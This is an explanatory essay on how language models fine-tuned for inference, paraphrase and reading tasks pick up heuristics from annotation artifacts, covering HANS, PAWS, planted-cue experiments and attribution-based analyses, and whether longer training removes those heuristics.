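# How early in fine-tuning language models learn heuristics from annotation artifacts, and whether longer training removes them

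## Annotation artifacts, and how to tell when a model has learned one

An annotation artifact is a pattern that links a surface feature to a label because of how people wrote or labelled a dataset, and that does not hold for the task in general. If the people who wrote a dataset's false statements often used the word "not", then "not" predicts the label "false" in that dataset, although many true sentences contain it. A language model can learn this pattern during fine-tuning, when a model already trained on large amounts of general text is trained further on labelled examples of one task. The model then has a heuristic, a decision rule based on the surface feature, and it answers correctly where the artifact holds and wrongly where it doesn't. Much of the research concerns how early in fine-tuning the heuristic appears and whether further training removes it.

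### How the artifacts got into the data

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). For example, if the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the correct label is entailment.

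Training a model on this task takes many pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152. Crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, or MNLI, which was collected in nearly the same way. Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. In both projects, workers got the label first and had to invent a sentence to fit it. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, an average of more than 200 sentences each, and people who invent that many sentences fall into habits.

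The bamboo example comes from SNLI, and its other two hypotheses show the habits well. For the neutral one, a worker added a purpose: the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family". For the contradiction, a worker put in a "not". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, went looking for such habits across both corpora. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information,

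$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is large when a word *w* turns up in sentences of class *c* more often than the separate frequencies of the word and the class would lead one to expect. Vague and generic words ("least", "animal", "outdoors") went with entailment, modifiers and added reasons with neutral, and negation with contradiction. So did "sleeping", since a sleeping person contradicts nearly any caption about an activity. Some of this probably came from the instructions themselves. Their sample caption had two dogs running through a field, and their sample of a true alternative was "There are animals outdoors".

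To measure how well annotators' habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without a premise, so the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. That guess scores 34.3% on SNLI, but the classifier scored 67.0%. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. A dataset can be lopsided in this way even if every label is correct.

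Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral and repeated the hypothesis-only test with BERT. BERT reached 72% accuracy on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written versions. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 data, mostly as a stock contradiction of the premise.

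A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains artifacts, but a model that sees both sentences may or may not use them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but about ten times as much pre-training text. They took SNLI pairs that simple artifact-based classifiers got right and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would have kept predicting the old label. RoBERTa predicted the new one 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% of the time when a neutral pair became an entailed one. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), however, reports a test with uninformative premises, in which RoBERTa's accuracy differed by 23.3 points between hypotheses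 with known artifacts and those without, and fell below chance on the latter. The set-ups differ, but both results make sense if RoBERTa uses the premise when it settles the label and otherwise relies on the wording of the hypothesis. Showing that a model has learned the heuristic requires test examples on which the heuristic fails.

### Word overlap, HANS and PAWS

The heuristic that researchers have followed most closely is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This works surprisingly well on crowd-written data, because annotators can quickly write a true hypothesis by cutting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of its other hypotheses.

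McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around this rule and two narrower versions of it. HANS is a challenge set, that is, a test set built so that a known heuristic fails on much of it. Its 30,000 pairs come from sentence templates, and in all of them the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Half are heuristic-consistent examples, whose correct label is the one the heuristic gives:

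- "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor".

The other half are counterexamples, which have the same surface feature and a different correct label:

- "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, classified about 84% of MNLI's own test pairs correctly. On HANS, it and three older models were nearly perfect on the half where the heuristic gives the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% on the counterexamples. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so a score near zero means that the models gave the heuristic's answer almost every time. BERT got every pair wrong in which the only change was that subject and object swapped places. People don't find the counterexamples harder than the other pairs. McCoy and colleagues had crowd workers try a sample of HANS, and the workers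 scored 75% where the answer was entailment and 77% where it was not.

PAWS does the same job for paraphrase. It tests models trained on QQP (Quora Question Pairs), about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, labelled for whether the two questions mean the same. According to the benchmark collection *GLUE* (2018), 63% of all QQP pairs differ in meaning, but only 20% do among the thousand or so pairs that consist of exactly the same words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, saw that a model could therefore label most of these same-word pairs correctly by assuming that the same words mean the same thing. They swapped words inside real questions, kept the results that a language model scored as natural English, and had five people judge each pair. The heuristic works on "What should I prefer study or job?" and "What should I prefer job or study?", but fails on "Can a bad person become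 good?" and "Can a good person become bad?".

BERT scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are real paraphrases, so BERT did barely better than it would have by labeling every pair a paraphrase. When Zhang and colleagues added 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training set, its score rose to 85%. McCoy and colleagues saw a similar recovery after adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI. These results suggest that much of the failure came from the training data, and less from limits on what the model can represent.

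### Why ordinary validation misses it

Fine-tuning proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples, and the training program measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct labels (the loss), then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce that loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so with batches of 32 an epoch takes about 12,270 steps. The model can change a lot before it is scored at the end of an epoch, so researchers who want to look sooner save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at chosen points in training, and test each one.

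Researchers normally decide how long to train a model by testing it on a development set, which is made up of labelled examples that the model never trains on. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes early stopping as ending training when the loss on this kind of data starts to rise, because after that point the model fits peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Many researchers use accuracy instead and keep the checkpoint that scores highest. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) notes that three or four epochs are typically enough for BERT and its relatives by this standard.

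The development set is a weak check because it is in-distribution data, produced by the same workers as the training set, with the same instructions and habits. "Not" predicts contradiction there too. MNLI has a second development set, with premises from five genres that are absent from training, but it is not much tougher because workers wrote its hypotheses to the same kind of prompt. On the corresponding test sets, the hypothesis-only classifier lost less than two points when it moved from the familiar genres to the new ones.

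Counterexamples to the word-overlap heuristic are also very rare in this data; McCoy and colleagues counted 261 in MNLI's whole training set. If the development set has a similar proportion, a model that gets every one wrong loses a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy, which is less than the ordinary variation between two training runs. A model that drops the heuristic in its sixth epoch therefore gains almost nothing on the development set, and someone who stopped at the third epoch for lack of progress would not see that longer training removes it.

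### Following two accuracies

Most of the later studies instead measure accuracy separately on heuristic-consistent examples and on counterexamples, at several checkpoints. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways accuracy could develop during fine-tuning. Each cell gives percent accuracy on consistent examples, then on counterexamples, for a task with two answers.

| | Early in epoch 1 | End of epoch 1 | End of epoch 3 | End of epoch 10 |
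|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic first, then abandoned | 98 / 3 | 97 / 10 | 95 / 45 | 94 / 80 |
| Heuristic first and kept | 98 / 3 | 98 / 4 | 98 / 5 | 98 / 6 |
| No heuristic | 70 / 66 | 82 / 79 | 88 / 86 | 90 / 88 |
| *Development accuracy, all three* | *78* | *83* | *84* | *84* |

The two models that start with the heuristic are indistinguishable early in the first epoch. By the end of the tenth, the one that abandoned it looks a lot like the one that never had it. Testing only the finished model therefore reveals little about the order of learning, and testing only early in the first epoch cannot show whether the heuristic will last. The table includes development accuracy because a barely trained model that answers "entailment" to everything would also score near 100 on the HANS entailment cases and near 0 on the non-entailment cases. The pattern points to a learned rule only when accuracy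 on ordinary data is already well above chance.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, subtract accuracy on the counterexamples from accuracy on the consistent examples. A large difference means heavy reliance on word overlap, but a drop in the difference can make a model look more improved than it is. When they fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI and tested it on the word-overlap part of HANS, the difference fell from 93.7 points after one epoch to 18.5 after six. Accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 3.6% to 43.5%, but accuracy on the consistent examples dropped from 97.3% to 62.0%. Since the two halves are equally large, overall accuracy only rose from roughly 50% to roughly 53%. The model relied much less on the heuristic but was only slightly better at the task, so both accuracies need to be reported.

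Counterexamples can be new to the model, as HANS and PAWS pairs are, or come from its training data. Some studies track training examples from epoch to epoch, as the data maps of dataset cartography do, which shows directly what the model learns early and late. But a rising score on training counterexamples is weaker evidence that the model has changed its rule than a rising score on new ones, because a model can memorise a few hundred exceptions one by one.

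That possibility is a reason to separate two claims that are often made together. The first is that models learn heuristic-consistent examples first and the counterexamples late or never. The second is that training past the point where development accuracy levels off can improve a model's behaviour out of distribution, on test data from a different source than the training data. If the model learns the late examples only by memorising them, the first claim is true, but the extra epochs don't improve its behaviour on sentences it has not seen.

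## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A model that fails on counterexamples early in fine-tuning may be following a heuristic, or the counterexamples may just be harder sentences that it would learn late anyway. HANS can't fully separate these explanations, because the examples that fit the heuristic and those that contradict it come from different sentence templates. In crowd-written data, the two kinds of example differ in even more ways.

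Several groups of researchers have therefore planted their own shortcuts by adding a cue to the data, such as a digit that stands for a label. They test the model on the same sentences twice, once with a cue for the correct label and once with a cue for a wrong one. If the model gets the first version right much earlier in training than the second, the cue must be the reason, because nothing else differs. Researchers can also use the comparison to detect a barely trained model that gives one answer to everything, since it would score the same on both versions. They can also choose how often the cue is wrong in training, which for a real artifact depends on what the annotators happened to write.

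### A digit that gives away the label

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, put a digit in front of the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. Each digit stood for a label (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral). For example, the contradictory hypothesis "Jobs never held onto an idea for long" began with a 0 when the digit was right and a 1 when it was wrong. They made four versions of the training set, in which the digit was right in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the pairs that had one. Every test pair had a digit, which was always right in one test set and always wrong in the other. A model that looks only at the digit scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

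BERT came very close to that. In fewer than 10,000 training steps (less than one epoch with batches of 32), its accuracy rose to about 100% with right digits and fell to almost 0% with wrong ones. This happened in all four versions, but was clearer in those where the digit was right more often. Accuracy with wrong digits then recovered. The table gives the accuracies at the end of training (three epochs in the standard set-up) and the approximate number of training pairs with a wrong digit.

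| Digit right in training | Training pairs with a wrong digit | Test: no digit | Test: right digit | Test: wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11,800 | 83.6 | 97.1 | 61.7 |
| 80% | 23,600 | 83.7 | 95.3 | 70.4 |
| 70% | 35,300 | 83.9 | 92.8 | 75.5 |
| 60% | 47,100 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 78.5 |

So BERT learned the shortcut first and then dropped much of it, with no change to the training method. The final gap between the two tests depended heavily on how often the digit was right. It was 35 points in the 90% version and 12 in the 60% version. The shortcut had little effect on accuracy for pairs without a digit, which varied by half a point across the four versions and was within a point of the 84.5% that BERT reached on unaltered MNLI.

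It isn't obvious that more epochs would close the rest of the gap, because within the training data the digit is useful evidence. Suppose that the wrong digits name each of the two wrong labels equally often. If the digit is right with probability $m$, then by Bayes' rule seeing it multiplies the odds of the label it names, against either of the other labels, by

$$\frac{m}{(1-m)/2} = \frac{2m}{1-m}.$$

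This factor is 18 for $m = 0.9$ and 3 for $m = 0.6$. In the 90% version, a wrong digit would therefore mislead even a model that made the best possible use of both the digit and the sentences, unless the sentences alone favoured the correct label by more than 18 to 1. BERT gets about one in six ordinary MNLI pairs wrong and is presumably unsure about many more. Some reliance on the digit lowers the training loss, and I expect this reliance to shrink mainly as the model gets better at the sentences.

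In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), a generative model also tended to fall back on a planted shortcut. The model, which does its intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words, was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with option C correct 75% of the time. Validation accuracy was only slightly lower than after training on the original set. But when the model was wrong, it chose C about 70% of the time, up from roughly 30%. This is consistent with the model using the shortcut mostly on questions it can't otherwise answer.

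BERT's recovery probably also depended on the 70% of pairs that had no digit. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) added a similar code to each of 20,000 MNLI training examples. When the code was right 90% of the time, a deliberately weak model scored 0% on the development set, which it could only do by following wrong codes. That model saw about 2,000 counterexamples and could get 90% of its training examples right without using either sentence. Utama and colleagues' BERT had about 275,000 pairs where only the sentences could help, and it could apply what it learned from them to the pairs with a digit. The two models also differ in strength, so the comparison can't settle how much the pairs without a digit contributed.

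### What a model learns from 2,000 examples

Utama and colleagues also tested how little data BERT needs to learn the digit shortcut. After one pass through 5,000 examples, a little over 1% of MNLI, it scored 93% when the digit indicated the correct label and 5% when it indicated a wrong one. It scored 40% on pairs without a digit, compared with about 33% for guessing, so it had learned the shortcut but almost nothing about entailment. However, its confidence was low, and for most pairs it gave its chosen label a probability of only about 0.4.

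Another copy of BERT went through 2,000 examples three times, and this one made confident predictions. Its accuracy was 98% with the right digit, 8% with a wrong digit and 61% with no digit. So a model can perform well above chance at the task and still ignore the sentences almost completely when a digit is present. Repeating a small sample made the model better at the task but did little to improve its accuracy on the counterexamples.

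These small-sample models were meant to pick out training examples that a shortcut can solve, so that a second model could give those examples less weight. To do this, they had to learn real artifacts as well as planted ones. Utama and colleagues trained ten of them on unaltered MNLI, each on 2,000 examples, and split the development set by whether a simple word-overlap classifier got a pair right. One run never did better than guessing. The others scored 79% to 85% on the pairs the classifier got right and 56% to 59% on the rest. With the split based on a hypothesis-only classifier, the figures were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%.

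The gap is about 25 points in both cases, compared with 90 points for the digit. Part of it may not come from the heuristics, since pairs that defeat a simple classifier may be harder in other ways. Accuracy of 48% to 59% is also well above chance for three labels, so these models had already learned something that works where the simple classifiers fail. Real artifacts do influence models early, but far less than the digit, which had near-total control.

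### Paired reading questions

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a shortcut that readers might actually use, unlike a digit, which has nothing to do with language. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage, and made two versions of each question. One version has a shortcut, and the other requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

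Their first dataset, QWM-Para, uses the question word as the shortcut, since a model can often answer a "who" question by finding the only person in the passage. Lai and colleagues took questions that start with "who", "when" or "where" and reworded them by machine translation from English to German to Chinese and back. They kept a reworded question only if it shared at most 25% of its content words with the sentence containing the answer. The challenging version pairs this question with the full passage, which may mention several people. For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentences that mention other people, so that the correct answer is the only person left.

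In the second dataset, SpM-Para, the shortcut is to find the sentence that shares words with the question. Lai and colleagues picked questions that share at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence, then reworded that sentence. The challenging version of each passage contains only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut version also contains the original. Both versions put the passage's sentences in random order. The first dataset has 7,072 pairs of questions, and SpM-Para has 8,514.

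Machine translation makes mistakes, so Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand, 20 pairs from each dataset. Four of the challenging questions were unanswerable because of bad paraphrases. Of the 36 answerable ones, 30 required paraphrasing, and the intended shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut questions. The data are good enough to compare averages, but about a sixth of the challenging questions are easier than intended, which probably makes the measured differences somewhat too small.

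To compare difficulty, they trained BERT on each version separately, using 1,000 questions. On QWM-Para, it reached an F1 score of 90% (F1 gives partial credit for partly correct answers) after 250 steps on the shortcut version and 350 on the challenging one. They also blocked part of BERT's last layer to see how many of its hidden units each version needs. BERT reached 91% with 96 units on the shortcut questions, but needed 384 to do so on the challenging ones. These scores are for the questions BERT was training on, so they measure how easily it can fit each version, not how well it answers new questions.

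A difference of 250 to 350 steps is modest, but it matters more when shortcut and challenging versions compete in the same training set. Lai and colleagues trained BERT and BiDAF, an older and much smaller reading model, on mixtures with 10% or 90% shortcut questions and tested them during training. In every combination of model, dataset and mixture, the score on shortcut questions rose faster at the start than the score on challenging ones. For example, BERT trained with 10% shortcut questions answered the shortcut version of one SpM-Para question correctly after 380 steps and the challenging version only after 630.

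The later course of training depended on the share of shortcut questions in the training data. When BiDAF was trained on QWM-Para with 10% shortcut questions, the gap between its F1 scores on shortcut and challenging questions peaked at 0.27 and then fell to 0.24, while its challenging score passed 60%. That is a small recovery, given that 90% of the training questions required the harder skill. With 90% shortcut questions, the shortcut score settled at about 85%, the challenging score barely moved for the next 800 steps, and the gap stayed wide. BERT's curves had the same general shape, although in some settings the gap levelled off instead of shrinking.

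Lai and colleagues found the reason themselves. Both models did much better on the shortcut questions of QWM-Para even after training on challenging questions alone. A model that guesses among the people in the passage is more likely to be right when the other people have been removed, so some of the gap reflects easier test questions and not a learned shortcut. They built another variant in which random people, times and places replace the names in the challenging passages, so that the question word no longer helps. With only challenging questions in training, the gap then nearly disappeared, and it came back as they added shortcut questions. The mixture does have an effect, but the 0.27 and 0.24 from the uncorrected dataset overstate how much the model relies on the shortcut.

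### Why the gap persists

Lai and colleagues suggest that once a model can answer most training questions with the shortcut, the few that remain "may not motivate" it to look for a better method. They offer this as a guess and didn't test it directly.

The way training works only partly supports this idea. Once the model has fitted the shortcut questions, they change its weights very little, and most of the remaining error comes from the challenging questions. Lai and colleagues trained BERT in batches of six, so with 10% challenging questions, about half the batches contain none. That would slow learning, but it doesn't explain why it would stop.

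A simpler explanation is that the model has too few challenging questions to learn from. The training sets were all the same size, so raising the share of shortcut questions from 10% to 90% cut the number of challenging ones in QWM-Para from about 5,700 to about 630. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) includes a control for this, in an experiment that planted a label word in front of SNLI hypotheses as the cue. One classifier was trained only on examples that the cue could not solve, so it could not learn the shortcut. Its accuracy still fell when the cue was usually right, because so few examples remained.

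This doesn't fully apply to the reading questions. The shortcut versions still contain the paraphrase, so a model could in principle learn paraphrasing from them too, though it doesn't need to. One could test the explanations by keeping the number of challenging questions fixed and adding more and more shortcut questions. If the score on challenging questions fell, the shortcut would be interfering with learning, and if it stayed the same, scarcity would be enough to explain the result. The digit experiment at least counts against a strong version of the guess. The shortcut also worked 90% of the time there, but BERT had about 11,800 counterexamples and its score on wrong digits rose from almost zero to 62%.

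### How much attribution falls on a planted token

Another way to track a shortcut is to estimate how much each word contributes to the model's prediction. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) did this for DistilBERT and MiniLM, two compact models similar to BERT, over five epochs of fine-tuning. The tasks were to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative (SST-2) and to decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Dhayalkar put a marker for the correct label in front of 80% of the training examples but added no markers to the validation data.

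The attribution of a word here is its input vector multiplied by the gradient of the model's output for the correct label, which roughly measures how strongly the output depends on that word. With $a_j(x)$ for the attribution of word $j$ in example $x$, and $s$ for the planted marker, the marker's share after epoch $t$ is

$$M_t = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{|a_s(x)|}{\sum_j |a_j(x)|}.$$

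This share peaked near the third epoch, while validation accuracy stayed high. The best accuracy in each setting was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than without the marker. A validation score of 90% on film reviews would not, on its own, have given anyone reason to suspect a shortcut.

Dhayalkar's third-epoch peak doesn't conflict with the finding that BERT learned a digit from 5,000 examples. The models could have started using the marker before the peak, and Dhayalkar measured attribution only once per epoch, which is too coarse to show when the marker first mattered. Dhayalkar also didn't test the models with wrong markers. By Dhayalkar's description, the marker was never wrong in training either, so the models had no counterexamples to learn from. A fall in the marker's share of attribution after the third epoch would not by itself show that the models had become able to resist a wrong marker.

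The stabilization point in the title is weaker evidence than it looks. Dhayalkar defines it as the first epoch at which the average of two consecutive changes in attribution is no larger than the median change over the whole run. It was epoch 3 in every run, with and without the marker. But five epochs give only four changes, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If they get steadily smaller, their median is $(D_3 + D_4)/2$, which is also the average that the rule computes for epoch 3. Any five-epoch run whose changes shrink steadily will therefore stabilize at epoch 3. The curve of the marker's share is informative, but the fact that it peaks near this point adds little.

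### From a planted digit to a real artifact

A digit in front of a sentence is about as simple as a feature can be, and entailment is hard. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether this difference in difficulty determines how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. They measured how easily a model can detect a feature by its minimum description length. To compute it, one trains a classifier for the feature on growing portions of the data, and after each portion counts the bits needed to encode the labels of the next:

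$$L = \sum_i \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{portion } i+1} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid x_n),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $i$ portions. A feature that the classifier picks up from a few examples has a small total.

The first experiments used a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2, while the feature that determined the label varied. When the label depended on whether the sequence contained a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network stopped making errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the training data. When the label depended on whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making errors even with a large proportion of counterexamples.

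Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, T5 and other language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. In one combination, the rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. They looked for the smallest proportion of counterexamples (training sentences for which the shortcut was wrong) at which a model became almost perfect. The easier the rule was to detect relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to detect than the shortcut, the models learned it even without counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every rule on its own, so their failures came from competition with the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues note that the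 correlation doesn't prove that ease of detection is the cause.

If they are right, the planted digit is close to the worst case, and artifacts that are harder to detect should affect models less. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, studied natural shortcuts in question-answering data. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that several shortcuts could solve equally well, and tested them on questions where only one worked. When the answer was a phrase in a passage, the models preferred to take it from the first sentence, and their score on questions where only this shortcut worked rose sharply in the first several hundred training steps. So a natural shortcut can appear about as early as Lai's artificial ones.

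The order was less simple for multiple-choice questions. Early in training the models relied more on word overlap between an option and the text, but by the end they relied more on single words that tend to occur in correct options. Shinoda and colleagues think that the design of these models makes overlap easy to detect from the start, while a link between a word and a label becomes detectable only after hundreds of steps. A single word is a simpler feature to describe than overlap, but the model has to see it often enough to learn what it predicts. A model can learn a planted digit much sooner because the digit appears in 30% of examples.

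Shinoda and colleagues also found that the easier shortcuts needed a smaller proportion of counterexamples, which seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Lovering and colleagues asked when a model solves the task almost perfectly. Shinoda and colleagues asked when its scores on consistent examples and counterexamples become equal. This took 70% counterexamples for answer position and 90% for word overlap. Planting shortcuts is meant to avoid a problem with natural data, where one group of questions may be harder than the other. If it is, equal scores are a poor sign that the shortcut is gone.

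*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) planted a realistic heuristic by further fine-tuning natural language inference models on machine-written pairs in which full word overlap always meant entailment. With no counterexamples in the training data, the heuristic grew stronger as training went on, and accuracy on the HANS counterexamples dropped towards zero.

Ordinary MNLI lies between this and the digit experiment. About 90% of its pairs with full word overlap are entailments, according to McCoy and colleagues, so the overlap heuristic is right about as often as the digit was in the 90% version. But MNLI has only 261 counterexamples to the heuristic, while the 90% version had about 11,800 counterexamples to the digit. BERT's recovery in that version is therefore a poor guide to how much the same number of epochs would weaken the overlap heuristic.

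## When word and label associations in real data are learned

Researchers who plant a shortcut know which examples it can solve. When annotators accidentally leave an artifact, researchers must first find the suspicious words and then show that the model depends on them. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues tried to do both in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), and concluded that models such as BERT pick up these words very early in training. Their conclusion fits the learning curves for planted digits and paired reading questions, but their experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear.

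They used MNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or isn't enough to settle it. FEVER has artifacts much like MNLI's. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) gave BERT only the claims, and it scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always guessing one label. They attribute this to how annotators made false claims, which was often by adding a negation to a claim.

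### Ranking words by local mutual information

To find suspicious words, Du and colleagues ranked every word in the training set by its local mutual information with each label:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

Here $p(w,y)$ is the share of all word occurrences that are *w* in an example with label *y*, and $p(y \mid w)$ is the share of *w*'s occurrences that are in examples with that label. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used. LMI multiplies it by how often the word and label occur together, which changes the ranking a great deal. The table shows this using natural logarithms and invented counts for a million words of text, a third of them in contradictions.

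| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | Logarithm | LMI (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 10,000 | 7,500 (75%) | 0.81 | 6,082 |
| the | 50,000 | 18,000 (36%) | 0.08 | 1,385 |
| hibernating | 10 | 10 (100%) | 1.10 | 11 |

"Hibernating" predicts its label perfectly but ranks last, because a model that learned it would get only ten examples right. That is a sensible reason to use LMI. Schuster and colleagues chose it because ranking by $p(y \mid w)$ alone favours rare words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ranked words that way and had to exclude any that occurred fewer than five times.

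The drawback of LMI is that it can rank common words highly even when they barely predict the label. In the middle row, "the" is barely associated with the label, yet its LMI is more than 100 times that of "hibernating". The same happens in real data. In Schuster and colleagues' ranking of two-word phrases for refuted FEVER claims, "did not" comes first, and 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims. But "to be" comes eighth with 50%, ahead of "unable to" with 88%. Du and colleagues assume the shortcuts are among the top 5% of words, which they describe as mostly stop words, punctuation, numbers and negations. Some of these are artifacts in the sense relevant here, but many are probably just common.

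### Which words influence the prediction

The next step was to find out which words the model uses. Du and colleagues did this with integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if one changed the input slightly. The trouble is that a model can be so sure of its answer that small changes make no difference, and then even the word that convinced it gets a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an input with no information, such as a list of zeros, and moving to the real input in small steps. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the total change in the input:

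$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $x'$ is the empty input and $F$ the model's output. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the empty one. Du and colleagues used 50 steps and the probability of the correct label. A word enters the model as hundreds of numbers, so they combined these into one score per word, which is always positive and so can't distinguish a word that favours the label from one that counts against it.

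The most influential word was in the top 5% by LMI in 25.3% of MNLI training examples and 10.8% of FEVER examples. At least one of the two most influential words was in the top 5% in 51.3% of MNLI examples and 26.9% of FEVER examples. Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on high-LMI words.

But 5% of the vocabulary is a much larger share of the text. The hundred most common English words make up about half of everything in print. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, a different group, counted 101,705 distinct words in MNLI's training set, so the top 5% is about 5,085 words. By Zipf's law, the *n*-th most common word occurs about 1/*n* times as often as the most common one. The 5,085 most common words would then account for roughly

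$$\frac{\ln 5085 + 0.58}{\ln 101705 + 0.58} \approx \frac{9.1}{12.1} \approx 75\%$$

of the text. LMI doesn't pick exactly these words, because a word can only rank high for a label with which it is positively associated. With three labels, that means one or two of them for nearly every word. So the top 5% for a single label should cover very roughly 25% to 50% of the text, and the three lists together about 75%.

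A word picked at random would therefore land in the top 5% at least about as often as the model's most influential word did. The estimate is crude, but it's enough to show that 25.3% doesn't establish a preference for high-LMI words. The second most influential words are also evidence against a preference. Among the MNLI examples whose most influential word was outside the top 5%, the second most influential word was inside it 35% of the time. For FEVER the figure is 18%, again higher than the 10.8% for the most influential word. If the model relied mainly on high-LMI words, we would expect them to appear most often as the most influential word.

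There is better evidence that the models concentrate on the hypothesis, the sentence that annotators wrote. It contained the most influential word for 76% of MNLI's entailments, 95% of its contradictions and 96% of its neutral pairs. These shares are far above half, even though the hypothesis is usually the shorter sentence. The model may still have used the premise, however. Du and colleagues added a bidirectional LSTM (an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions) on top of BERT, and computed the attributions only for this added part. The LSTM's input for each word is a vector from BERT's last layer, which already combines information from both sentences. A high score for "not" may therefore partly reflect information from the premise.

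Attribution scores can also be wrong about which word matters. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted tokens that decided the label and checked that the trained models almost always followed them, so they knew which word should rank first. For BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros ranked a single planted token first in only 29% to 59% of examples, depending on the dataset, while the size of the gradient did so in 99%. Integrated gradients did much better on LSTMs, at 78% or more, so it may describe Du and colleagues' added network fairly well. But their scores don't trace predictions back through BERT to the words, so they don't show what BERT learns from those words.

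### Shortcut examples before hard ones

Du and colleagues then gave every training example a shortcut score with two parts. The first, $u$, is 1 if either of the two most influential words is in the top 5% by LMI, and 0 otherwise. The second, $v$, compares the model after the first epoch with the final model, which had trained for six. If the two give different answers, $v$ is 0. If they agree, it is the cosine similarity of their attribution scores,

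$$v = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_6}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_6\rVert},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_6$ list the score of each word at the two points. A value near 1 means that the model was already relying on the same words after one epoch. They added $u$ and $v$ and rescaled the sum to lie between 0 and 1.

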